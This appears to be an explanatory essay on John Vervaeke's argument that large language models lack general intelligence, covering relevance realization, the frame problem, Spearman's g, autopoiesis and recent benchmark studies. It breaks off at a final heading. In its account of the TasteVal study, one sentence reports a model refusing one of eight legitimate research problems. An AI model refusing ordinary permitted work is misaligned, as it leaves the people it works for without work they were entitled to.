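# John Vervaeke's argument that large language models lack general intelligence

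## What is relevance realization, and why would a general intelligence need it?

In April 2023 John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, published a video essay called *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take*. It is about an hour and 49 minutes long and also features two colleagues from the Vervaeke Foundation, executive director Ryan Barton and media director Eric Foster. Vervaeke later said on the physicist Brian Keating's podcast, *Into the Impossible*, that he made the essay after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wanted to work out what such machines and any successors mean for science, philosophy and spiritual life, and the essay has a part on each.

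In the essay, Vervaeke argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neither generally intelligent nor rational because they take their sense of what matters from people and have no needs of their own. According to the published description of his later lecture *What AI Can Never Be*, however, he grants that LLMs show "forms of generalized intelligence" but argues that they lack a body and do not care about anything.

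The essay also led to a book, *Mentoring the Machines*. Shawn Coyne, an editor and publisher, thought the argument was important but written too academically, and offered to rewrite it for general readers. He and Vervaeke planned the book in four parts that follow the order of the essay. Coyne supplies most of the narrative and the analogies, while Vervaeke oversees the argument. The title comes from Vervaeke's comparison of AI development to raising a child, which would make little sense if he thought machines could never become intelligent.

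Both works rest on Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization, which he has been developing since the 1990s. Relevance realization is his term for the process by which an agent picks out what matters from far more information and options than it could check. The theory began as an answer to an old problem in AI.

### The frame problem

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the difficulty in his essay "Cognitive Wheels" (1984) with a story about a robot. The robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a bomb is about to go off. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this, but has not worked out that moving the wagon will move the bomb.

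Its designers build a new robot that deduces the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb explodes just after this robot finishes proving that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers then build a robot that sorts the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones and ignores the latter. The bomb goes off again while this robot sits outside the room, because it has to find each of thousands of irrelevant consequences and label it as irrelevant in order to ignore it.

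The frame problem is the problem of how a system can ignore what is irrelevant without first checking everything for relevance. The name originally referred to a narrower puzzle in logic about how to state what an action leaves unchanged. Logicians have largely dealt with that puzzle, and philosophers mostly use the name in the wider sense. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act with sensitivity to what is relevant in a context.

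A problem can have too many possible solutions to check them all. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described a problem as a starting state, a goal state and a set of operations that turn one state into another. If F operations are available at each step and the solution takes D steps, there are F^D possible paths. In *Problem Formulation*, a lecture from his series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke borrows an example from the psychologist Keith Holyoak. A chess game with 30 legal moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60 paths, or about 4 × 10^88. A computer checking a billion billion paths per second would need about 4 × 10^70 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Dividing the work equally among all the connections in a brain, which Vervaeke puts at about 5 × 10^15, would not help much, because each would still have more than 10^72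 paths to check.

Computers nevertheless play chess better than any human. They use heuristics, methods that raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it, to search only a small part of the possible sequences of moves. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned where to search by playing against itself. A large search space therefore does not by itself stop a machine. But AlphaZero's designers had already specified the board, the legal moves and what counted as winning. Someone trying to save a failing business has no such list of moves, and may be wrong about what the problem is.

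Heuristics can also mislead. A player who always fights for the centre of the board can lose to an opponent who notices the habit and attacks at the edge. Any rule that fixes in advance where to look also biases the agent against looking elsewhere. Vervaeke concludes that the shortcuts that make an agent intelligent also make it prone to deceive itself, a point that matters for his account of rationality. An agent that meets many kinds of problem therefore needs some way of changing its shortcuts as the situation changes. A further rule for choosing among them would not be enough, because the agent would then need a way of changing that rule too.

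### A theory of the process

In *Exploring the Mind*, an interview for the Active Inference Institute, Vervaeke argues that a special part of the brain for detecting relevance would not explain how we detect it, since that part would itself have to know what to pay attention to. Evolution cannot have supplied it with a ready-made list, because natural selection can only respond to things that stay the same for a long time and affect reproduction, and relevance changes by the second. For example, when someone hears the words "left big toe", a toe that was of no interest a moment ago becomes relevant.

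Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, treated the problem as central to cognitive science. They argued that the field's usual tools of explanation already presuppose relevance. To represent a cup, for example, a mind has to select a few of the cup's endless properties, perhaps that it is graspable and full, and leave out others, such as its distance from the moon. If representing something already requires a judgement of relevance, then representations cannot explain relevance at the deepest level.

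They also denied that there can be a scientific theory of what is relevant. Vervaeke explains the reasoning in episode 30 of the lecture series. A science generalizes over things that share stable properties. Every sample of pure gold melts at the same temperature, so a chemist who measures one sample learns the melting point of all the others. Smoke under a door and a friend's pause before answering can both be relevant, but they have nothing in common except that they matter to somebody at the time, so a person who studies the smoke learns nothing about the pause.

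*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, compares relevance to biological fitness. No trait makes an organism fit in every environment, and no factor is relevant in every situation. Thick fur, for example, helps an animal in the Arctic but can kill it in the desert. Darwin did not need a list of fit traits because he described a process in which organisms vary and the environment removes some of the variants. That process is the same everywhere, though the traits it produces differ from place to place. Vervaeke wants a similar theory for attention and action, one that explains how agents come to find things relevant without giving a general answer to what those things will be.

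The analogy with evolution is weak in how it accounts for selection. Evolution doesn't require anyone to judge which variants are better, because the unfit leave fewer descendants. But a mind needs some way to drop useless options, and if that requires already recognizing which ones are useless, the explanation assumes the ability it is meant to explain. Vervaeke answers that the selection is economic. Attention, time and bodily energy are limited, and the processes that compete for them can determine where they go without any of those processes judging relevance.

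### Opponent processing

The competition takes the form of what Vervaeke calls opponent processing, in which two processes that work in opposite directions continually adjust each other. His favourite example is the autonomic nervous system, whose sympathetic branch raises the body's arousal and whose parasympathetic branch lowers it. No fixed level of arousal would suit every situation, and an average one would leave a person too drowsy to escape a tiger and too alert to sleep. Because the two branches continually counteract each other, arousal can change with the situation.

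The 2012 paper proposes similar pairs for cognition. One sets compression, which reduces experience to a general pattern, against particularization, which keeps the details of the case. Another sets exploiting what already works against exploring for something better. A further mechanism shifts resources among goals, as when hunger takes priority over everything else.

Someone who starts a job in an unfamiliar town might eat lunch at five places in her first week. Compression turns those five meals into a rule, such as that places with a queue are good. The rule lets her guess about a café she has never entered, which a mere record of past lunches could not do, but it discards details such as the terrible soup at the busiest place. Particularization keeps those details, but on its own it would give her no idea where to go if all five places were shut. Statisticians face the same tension when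 they fit a curve to data. A straight line misses most of the points but may predict new ones well, while a curve that passes through every point also fits the noise.

There is good evidence that brains compress information. Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, describe a long tradition of viewing the vertebrate nervous system as compressing sensory signals into fewer, more stable and more relevant ones. The compression loses information, so the brain has to infer the missing details when it remembers. This evidence supports compression, which is half of one of Vervaeke's pairs of opposed processes, but it does not settle whether the other half keeps compression in check as he proposes.

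The newcomer must also choose between going back to her favourite place and trying another. Suppose the favourite is worth 7 points out of 10 to her, while an untried place is worth 5 on average and has a one-in-ten chance of being a 9. Trying a new place loses her 2 points on average that day, but if it turns out to be a 9, she gains 2 points on every remaining day. The average gain is 0.2 points per remaining day, so exploring is worthwhile if she is staying for more than ten more days. The same menu in an unfamiliar window is therefore worth reading in her first month but not in her last week.

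The two pairs affect each other. Exploring gives her new particulars, compression turns them into a revised rule, and the rule affects where she explores next. Her own actions are part of this loop, since where she eats today changes what she notices tomorrow. In Vervaeke's theory, this loop of sensing and moving has the same role as reproduction in Darwin's. Options vary, most are eliminated, and the rest go through the loop again.

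The lunch calculation was easy only because the numbers were given. A pocket calculator can do it once somebody has made the harder decision that taste and length of stay count and the colour of the door does not. Vervaeke and his co-authors think that many opposed processes, working at many scales in the body and brain, make this decision together. This is a reasonable proposal about what kind of mechanism to look for, but one can accept every pair of processes on their list and still doubt that the pairs together solve the frame problem.

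### What predictive processing adds

In 2022 Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and Vervaeke combined this account with predictive processing, the theory that a mind works by predicting its inputs and correcting its errors. On this theory, the brain holds expectations at many levels, from the edge of a shape to the course of a conversation. Higher levels send predictions down, and mismatches travel back up and revise the expectations.

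Not every mismatch deserves the same response. *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, an introduction to and critique of the theory's use in psychiatry, describes "precision weighting" as the brain's running estimate of how reliable a signal is. In the simplest mathematical version, the brain combines an expectation e with a sensory reading s in proportion to their precisions, p and q:

estimate = (p × e + q × s) / (p + q)

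A driver remembers that the turning is 2 kilometres ahead, but a glimpse of the road suggests 1 kilometre. On a clear day, sight might deserve three times the weight of memory, so the estimate is 1.25 kilometres. In fog, the weights might be reversed, and the same memory and glimpse would give an estimate of 1.75 kilometres.

Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke argue that trade-offs in this weighting are central to an agent's ability to ignore things intelligently. Turning up the precision of a signal means attending to it, so the weighting offers a possible mechanism for relevance realization. Vervaeke also takes from the theory the idea that an intelligent agent has to anticipate. Anticipating and ignoring depend on each other. An agent that looks further ahead has more possible futures to consider, and so more to ignore.

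The difficulty is that a signal can be reliable without being relevant. A clock's ticking is an extremely reliable signal, yet people stop hearing it within minutes. A theorist can reply that the brain weights signals by their bearing on the current task, but that is very close to what the theory was supposed to explain. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, is sympathetic to much of this work but still uses the frame problem to challenge its proponents, and he treats the claim that relevance just is precision weighting as a reply he has to answer. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines active inference, the branch of the theory that also covers action, and concludes that neither it nor any other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem of relevance. Vervaeke's account is best read as one serious candidate for solving a problem that is still open.

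### General intelligence

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed unrelated. He inferred a common factor, which he called g, for general intelligence. In the simplest model, each test depends partly on g and partly on something specific to that test, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with g. If one test correlates with g at 0.8 and another at 0.7, the two should correlate at 0.56.

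Vervaeke tries to explain what lies behind the factor. If one ability helps with every test, every problem should require it, and finding the relevant information looks like a good candidate. Vervaeke and Leo Ferraro linked relevance realization to general intelligence in the brain in a 2013 chapter. In his interview with the Active Inference Institute, Vervaeke says the general ability is relevance realization and anticipation working together. He therefore thinks a general intelligence, natural or artificial, would need relevance realization.

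The inference from g to this mechanism is weaker than it looks. Spearman's g describes differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree could be essential to every test and contribute nothing to g. Vervaeke therefore needs evidence that people who are better at realizing relevance also score higher. The correlations between test scores also do not require a single cause. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern appears if each test draws on a different but overlapping sample of many small, independent abilities. The argument that a general problem solver must cope with the frame problem does not depend on g and is stronger without it.

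### Self-making

Things are relevant to someone, and Vervaeke traces this to autopoiesis, or self-making, in which a system continually produces and maintains itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the 1970s, with the living cell as their model. A cell takes in nutrients and uses them to build, among other things, its own membrane. The membrane keeps the cell's chemistry together, and without it the building would stop. A whirlpool also keeps its shape while water passes through it, but it does not make the parts that hold it together. Vervaeke calls a system like the whirlpool self-organizing and reserves "self-making" for systems like the cell.

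A self-making system has real needs. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will fall apart without food, whether or not anybody is watching. Vervaeke uses "care" to mean having a stake of one's own in some information because one's continued existence depends on it. On his view, even a single-celled paramecium realizes relevance in a small way when it swims towards food and away from poison. Opponent processing itself doesn't seem to require a living body, so the claim about care needs a separate argument.

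### How developers train a language model

LLMs acquire their abilities differently. Developers first train a model to predict text. Software splits an enormous collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token the human author wrote. A standard measure of the error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the error a little smaller, and repeats this across the whole collection. The University of Alberta's *About Generative AI* explains that ChatGPT produces sentences and essays by estimating the probabilities of word sequences.

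A model with only this training continues text, and may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore add a stage that uses human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the language model towards the kind of answer people rate highly. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both kinds of training when Vervaeke made his essay. Since 2024, developers have relied much more on a further stage, in which a model attempts mathematics or programming problems and a program checks its answers.

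## Why does Vervaeke say that LLMs are not generally intelligent, and does the evidence bear him out?

The day before he planned to record the essay, Vervaeke took questions from his supporters online. One asked whether GPT-4 was realizing relevance. He answered that it was to some degree, but that to a significant degree it was not.

The "yes" comes from his own theory. LLMs are deep neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many layers of simple units. In 2012 he and his co-authors argued that this kind of learning both compresses and particularizes, one of the theory's pairs of opposed processes. He also counts predicting the next word as predictive processing, though of a limited kind, because the model predicts only text and text is "a very artificial environment". He took GPT-4's success as support for his theory, since a machine that carries out parts of relevance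 realization had turned out to be powerful.

He thought GPT-4 lacked other parts, such as the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, but he did not think any of them impossible to build or even very far off. His denial that LLMs are generally intelligent rests on two further claims, one about where their sense of relevance comes from and one about how uneven their abilities are. (He also argues that nothing is relevant to a system that cares about nothing, which is a separate matter.)

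### Borrowed relevance

Vervaeke argues that people have already made many of the judgements about relevance that a model would otherwise have to make. A recipe gives the oven temperature but not the colour of the kitchen tiles, so a model trained on recipes never has to learn that the tiles don't matter. In his terms, writers have turned their judgements of relevance into statistical relationships between words. People also choose what to put online and how to organize it, and human raters then steer the model towards the answers they prefer. To the extent that GPT-4 relies on this, he says, it imitates relevance realization without explaining it.

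Vervaeke concludes that LLMs are not much of a scientific breakthrough. He argues that an explanation of intelligence that starts from the judgements of intelligent beings leaves out the hard part, which is how they make those judgements. It also does not explain how a chimpanzee picks out what matters without learning from text.

This argument better supports the claim that LLMs don't explain intelligence than the claim that they lack it. A hot-air balloon flies, although a theory of balloons doesn't explain how a sparrow does. An LLM could likewise be intelligent in a way that doesn't explain the intelligence of chimpanzees. Even the claim about explanation may be too strong, because deep learning also works on images and games. If it carries out part of relevance realization, as Vervaeke grants, then the learning method might explain something about a chimpanzee's brain even if the human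 text does not. GPT-4's success is also weaker evidence for his theory of what happens when a machine realizes relevance for itself the more that success depends on borrowed judgement.

People also borrow their sense of what is relevant. A medical student learns from teachers and textbooks which symptoms matter. Other doctors worked this out first, but nobody denies that she can diagnose patients, because whether she has the ability doesn't depend on how she got it. A defender of Vervaeke could reply that she can also handle cases her teaching didn't cover. If a patient fits no textbook description, she can still notice that the rash appeared after a change of job. On this view, if a model has only borrowed its sense of relevance from people, there is reason to expect it to fail in new situations where it has nothing to borrow, and this can be tested.

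The newer stage of training, in which a program checks the model's answers, also depends less on human judgement. Nobody has to mark which steps were worth trying, because the training reinforces steps that lead to right answers. People still choose the problems and decide what counts as a right answer, but they specify less of how to reach it.

In some cases, the relevance still plainly comes from people. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested whether language models could judge the quality of research ideas in management. Eleven leading models barely beat chance. The researchers then trained models on journals' publication decisions, and these models judged unseen ideas better than both the leading models and human experts. This fits Vervaeke's account of where the models' judgement comes from. But it is harder to call this "imitation",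 since the trained models outperformed the individual experts they might have been imitating.

### One uneven machine

Vervaeke also claims that LLMs lack g, Spearman's common factor. In the question session he said that GPT-4 could score in the top tenth of applicants to Harvard. But when someone had it summarize and evaluate one of his talks, he and an academic friend found the result "canned" and "generic", worth about a C in the last years of high school. In an early 2024 conversation with the icon carver Jonathan Pageau and the philosopher D. C. Schindler, he contrasted a top score on a Harvard law exam with a poor grade 11 philosophy essay. Vervaeke said that if Pageau took a mathematics test and a reading test, each score would strongly predict the other, and that this is not true of the machines.

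The trouble is that g concerns differences across many individuals, and Vervaeke describes the profile of one. Suppose that three invented models take a law exam and write an essay:

| | Law exam | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 |
| Model B | 75 | 40 |
| Model C | 90 | 50 |

Every model scores much higher in law than in essays, and the best model has the widest gap. Yet the correlation between law and essay scores is a perfect 1, because each increase in the law score comes with a proportionate increase in the essay score. If the essay scores had been 50, 30 and 40 instead, the correlation would have been −0.5, which would have counted against a common factor. GPT-4's results alone could fit either a positive or a negative correlation.

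Such gaps are less rare in people than one might think, which weakens Vervaeke's best answer, that people seldom have them. Students who do brilliantly on exams but write dull essays are familiar at universities. Correlations between human mental tests average about 0.45 to 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.5, about 23% of people at the 90th percentile on one test will be below average on the other. Law exams and essays both depend on verbal skill, so a correlation of 0.6 may be fairer, but that still leaves about 17%.

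The stranger gaps are those in which a model does expert work and then fails at something almost any adult can do. These gaps support the claim that a generally intelligent system should have broader abilities. They have little to do with g, because g describes differences between people and nearly everyone has these skills. Vervaeke would do better to drop Spearman here and argue directly from the gaps.

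### What the factor studies found

Researchers have also looked for a common factor properly, by comparing many models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 LLMs on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in human studies.

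Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the tendency is stronger than in people. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, since similar tests correlate more highly and none of the 12 measured spatial ability. But Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal tests in a standard human battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or something more like acquired knowledge.

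Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). But comprehension correlated with both reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43). The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. For benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68.

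Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of different ages. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show high correlations whatever the tests measure. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, one component explained 90% of the variation, and it still explained 77% after he subtracted the steady improvement over time.

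Krakauer also found signs that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the second, named after Anthropic's Claude models, tended to be good at tasks that require acting as an agent but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. If developers keep specializing their models, Vervaeke's claim could become truer than it was when he made it.

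As a claim about correlations, though, it was wrong. That doesn't mean the models are generally intelligent, and Spearman's statistics can't settle the question either way. Pocket calculators might pass the same test. Expensive ones tend to have more functions and more digits, so those that did well on one kind of sum would tend to do well on others. In LLMs, the common factor could come from size and the amount of training, which improve almost everything at once. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of adjustable values in a model correlated at 0.54 with its general score.

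### Can the models choose what matters?

A more direct test would give a model a new situation and see whether it picks out what matters. Oka (2025) tried this with the frame problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide and lists ten facts, including that mimosa is in bloom in a park, that an apartment building could collapse at any moment and that trains are running late. The model has to decide which facts affect a visitor's route to the library, then revise its advice when a path closes and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

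Thirteen model versions each answered five times, and ChatGPT 4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT 4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models averaged 28, and another scored zero every time.

This is weak evidence that LLMs have overcome the frame problem. The test used only one scenario, included no people for comparison, and was marked by one of the models being tested. The prompt includes no map, so there is no best route to find. Above all, it lists ten facts and asks which ones matter, which is a much easier job than the one Dennett's robot faced without such a list. Vervaeke could fairly say that the person who wrote the prompt had already done most of the relevance realization.

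Research is a better test, because there are always more possible experiments than a scientist has time to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose among them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems in AI research, with no solutions online, on subjects such as selecting training data and predicting human preferences. The model under test proposed an experiment, a separate AI agent coded and ran it, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The model could use up to 40 hours on one specialized AI chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt became the standard.

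The score measures how little computing a model needed to reach a result, compared with the best human. If the human needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model scored 2. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts. It refused to do one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out of all the scores hardly changed the result.

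This is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs only repeat human judgements of relevance. Nobody had written down which experiments would work on these problems. The model had to ignore most of the possibilities, learn from its failures and decide when to stop improving one idea and try another. That last decision involves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting that Vervaeke found missing in GPT-4. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that this kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly.

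But people set the problems, and a program scored each attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for their quick feedback and easily checked answers. The models did not have to decide which problem was worth working on, and the evidence on that ability is more favourable to Vervaeke.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, showed 19 models summaries of 22 papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder as examples of good work, then asked them to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers without knowing which were which. They preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of nearly all the models released in 2026. They still mostly thought that Snyder's research questions would teach us more.

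Models also have trouble judging other people's ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time, even after they had discussed their disagreements and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about.

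The human graders in the politics study did not agree consistently about which questions were good, so the models may have had no clear target. Both studies also measure relevance by what people prefer, so a model that valued different questions for good reasons would appear to fail. Still, the results roughly fit Vervaeke's argument, since the models are strong where someone has specified the goal and weaker where they have to work out what is worth doing.

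### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, however, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They were not responding to Vervaeke. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary. But we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without examining their brains, and they think we should judge machines the same way. By that standard, they argue, we already have more evidence of general intelligence in LLMs than we demand for any individual person.

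Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition mentions almost all human cognitive tasks, yet the four writers dismiss the demand that a machine be able to control a body because they consider it human-centred. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in new situations, and found the four writers' reply much too brief.

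Tim Maudlin's objection is the closest to Vervaeke's. A machine that looked up its answers in an enormous table, which listed a good answer to every question anyone might type, would perform perfectly, but only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent. When a person gives a good answer, we have reason to think it came about in roughly the way our own answers do. We lack that reason with a computer, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence.

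Maudlin is right that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. But the table works only if somebody has already filled in the answers, and nobody had done that for the problems in *TasteVal*. Good performance on new problems doesn't show that a model thinks as we do, but it does make it much less likely that the intelligence belongs entirely to the people whose writing the model learned from.

Vervaeke may no longer disagree with this as much as he once did. The description of his May 2025 lecture includes the concession that LLMs have some general intelligence, but it also lists a chapter called "LLMs and the Illusion of Generalization", and the wording may not be his. He was already ambivalent in the April 2023 question session, when he said that GPT-4 "doesn't really have intelligence yet" and later in the same answer called it "highly intelligent". On the most charitable reading, he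 accepts what the models can do but denies that they do it in the way a general intelligence would.

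## Must an intelligent system be alive and care about something?

Even if a model handled every new problem as well as a person, Vervaeke would still have an objection. It builds on his point that things are always relevant to someone, and runs as follows:

1. Information is relevant only to something that has needs.
2. Only a self-making system has needs of its own.
3. LLMs are not self-making.
4. So nothing is relevant to an LLM, and it only imitates relevance realization.

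Few people dispute that LLMs are not self-making, since engineers supply their electricity and replace their broken chips. Vervaeke grants that a network organizes itself during training, because nobody sets its numbers by hand, but in his terms this makes it more like a whirlpool, which only organizes itself, than a cell, which also makes itself. People disagree about whether relevance requires needs, and whether only self-making systems have needs.

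A vet can work out which symptoms matter to a dog's survival, although her own survival doesn't depend on them. So whoever judges relevance need not be the one whose survival is at stake. Vervaeke could reply that the vet cares about the dog or her fee, and that she couldn't care about anything if she weren't alive. That is true of vets, but her care explains why she examines the dog. She knows to check its gums because of her training, which a model might have without caring about anything.

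### Small worlds and large worlds

The fullest academic defence of the argument is a 2024 paper by Jaeger and colleagues, including Vervaeke. They borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, such as a game of chess, where the problem is already defined, and large worlds, where an animal has to turn its situation into a problem before it can solve it. They argue that organisms live in a large world and algorithms operate in small ones, so an algorithm never encounters the problem of relevance.

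Vervaeke and his colleagues argue that an organism can cope with a large world because it has goals. Its first goal is to stay alive, and this goal comes from its precariousness, meaning that it will fall apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is pursuing its own goal, although it is not aware of anything. A program cannot perish, so they think it has no reason to act, and somebody else has to start it and give it a target.

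They then argue that no algorithm could fully capture relevance realization. An algorithm that looks for relevant facts has to search a set of candidates, and nobody can list that set in advance because there are endless ways of dividing up a situation. A programmer can't define the set by a rule either, because relevant things have no property in common. They also can't work out one relevant fact from another, because nobody knows beforehand how the facts will be connected. A further algorithm to narrow down the candidates would face the same difficulty, and so on without end. Heuristics don't help, because an agent has to know roughly what kind of problem it faces before it can choose one. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance realization has to come before formal reasoning, because it turns a messy situation into a formal problem.

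They also give a biological reason. Following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, they argue that the parts of an organism produce one another in a way that no computation can capture completely. An organism's actions also change its goals and opportunities, so no list of its possible futures stays complete. They accept that a computer can simulate parts of this process.

The endless regress is a real difficulty, but it applies to organisms as much as to programs. A bacterium responds to sugar because ancestors that did so left more descendants, so it doesn't have to choose among endless ways of dividing up its surroundings. Jaeger and colleagues count this inherited habit as basic relevance realization. If trial and error over generations can stop the regress in a bacterium, it is hard to see why trial and error in training couldn't do the same in a network. They could answer that the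 network's habits serve somebody else, whereas the bacterium's serve the bacterium. That may be right, but then the argument about algorithms depends on the argument about needs and adds little to it.

Rosen's claim, which other theorists dispute, would not settle this question either, because it is about whether a computation can reproduce everything an organism might do. A machine could pick out what matters in a hospital without doing all of that.

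### Can a network meet only problems coded in advance?

The paper's boldest step is to infer that because an algorithm runs on a formal system, it can deal only with problems coded in advance. A neural network does only arithmetic, but that doesn't limit it to such problems, just as a fixed alphabet didn't stop people from writing about penicillin once it was discovered. Engineers who train a network to recognize animals specify the format of the images and a measure of error. They don't specify floppy ears, yet researchers have found units in such networks that respond to them.

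Networks can also learn the rules of a task. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) cite DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned computer games without anyone encoding the rules.

Jaeger and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say that people can code a problem "explicitly or implicitly", and that networks that learn without labels still work within an implicit frame. But if "implicitly" covers everything a network could learn from its data, no result could count against the claim. By the same reasoning, a child's genes and surroundings implicitly code every problem she will ever meet. People did, however, give MuZero the score it had to raise. So the argument is much stronger about where a machine's goals come from than about which categories it can learn.

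The paper is also hard to reconcile with what Vervaeke said in 2023. He then held that deep learning carries out part of relevance realization, whereas the paper says that algorithms never encounter the problem. If the paper is right, GPT-4 cannot have carried out even part of relevance realization. The paper also criticizes two accounts that Vervaeke had helped to develop, the economic account of how an agent divides its resources and the one based on predictive processing. It says that the first, and formal versions of the second, remain "embedded in a thoroughly computationalist framework" and do not explain where goals come from. The paper has five authors, so Vervaeke may not agree with every sentence.

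In 2023 Vervaeke said that the lack of autopoiesis was no long-term barrier to genuine AI, and that a former student was working on artificial versions of it. The paper denies that machines can be true agents, but by "machines" it means algorithms and the hardware that runs them. A vat of chemicals that built and repaired itself could count as an organism, even if people had mixed the chemicals. Vervaeke can therefore deny that software on ordinary computers could be intelligent and still expect people to create intelligence some other way.

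### The functionalist reply

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by its causes and effects. They can reject the premise that only a self-making system has needs or goals of its own. On their view, a goal is whatever steers a system's behaviour in the right way, whether or not the system would die without it.

Barandiaran and Almendros reject functionalism but give a good illustration of it. Someone reads in an app that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep rain off, and takes one. An LLM can't see the sky, but it can make the same inference, since she relied on the forecast and didn't look at the sky either. It can also tell her to take an umbrella, though it can't carry one itself.

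A functionalist can also point to people whose goals threaten their survival. A hunger striker still notices which newspapers matter to her cause, and her need for food doesn't explain why they matter. Barandiaran and Almendros answer such cases by arguing that norms can also arise from a person's habits, which sustain one another and form an identity that she acts to preserve. This is plausible, but it weakens the link between goals and metabolism. If habits can give rise to goals, a machine might have goals of its own without being alive in the way a cell is.

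Barandiaran and Almendros deny that LLMs are autonomous agents. Their argument is similar in kind to Vervaeke's, though they are not responding to him. They say that an agent must sustain itself, derive its norms from what it needs to continue existing, and initiate its interactions with its surroundings. The last condition excludes cases like a nurse looking after a hospital patient, where the patient benefits but is not the one acting.

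An LLM does not sustain itself, and people chose the measure of error used to train it. It comes closer to being a source of action, because each word it produces becomes part of its input, and engineers can give it memory, plans and tools. But it still needs a prompt to start. Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that a model can often find its own mistakes when asked, but never does so unprompted. This is weaker evidence now that developers train models to check their own work, as Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge.

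Barandiaran and Almendros call an LLM an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. People wrote the training texts for a purpose, so a model's output has the structure of purposeful action even though the model has no purpose itself. This explains how something without goals could write a good plan, which calling the output "imitation" does not. They also criticize people who dismiss LLMs as stupid machines, because a talking library can change how people think and act.

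The claim that LLMs borrow relevance from people does not require any premise about life either. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue, without using such a premise, that the models' apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience. Someone could therefore accept Vervaeke's point about borrowed relevance and reject his argument that an intelligent system must care about something.

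### Birds and aeroplanes

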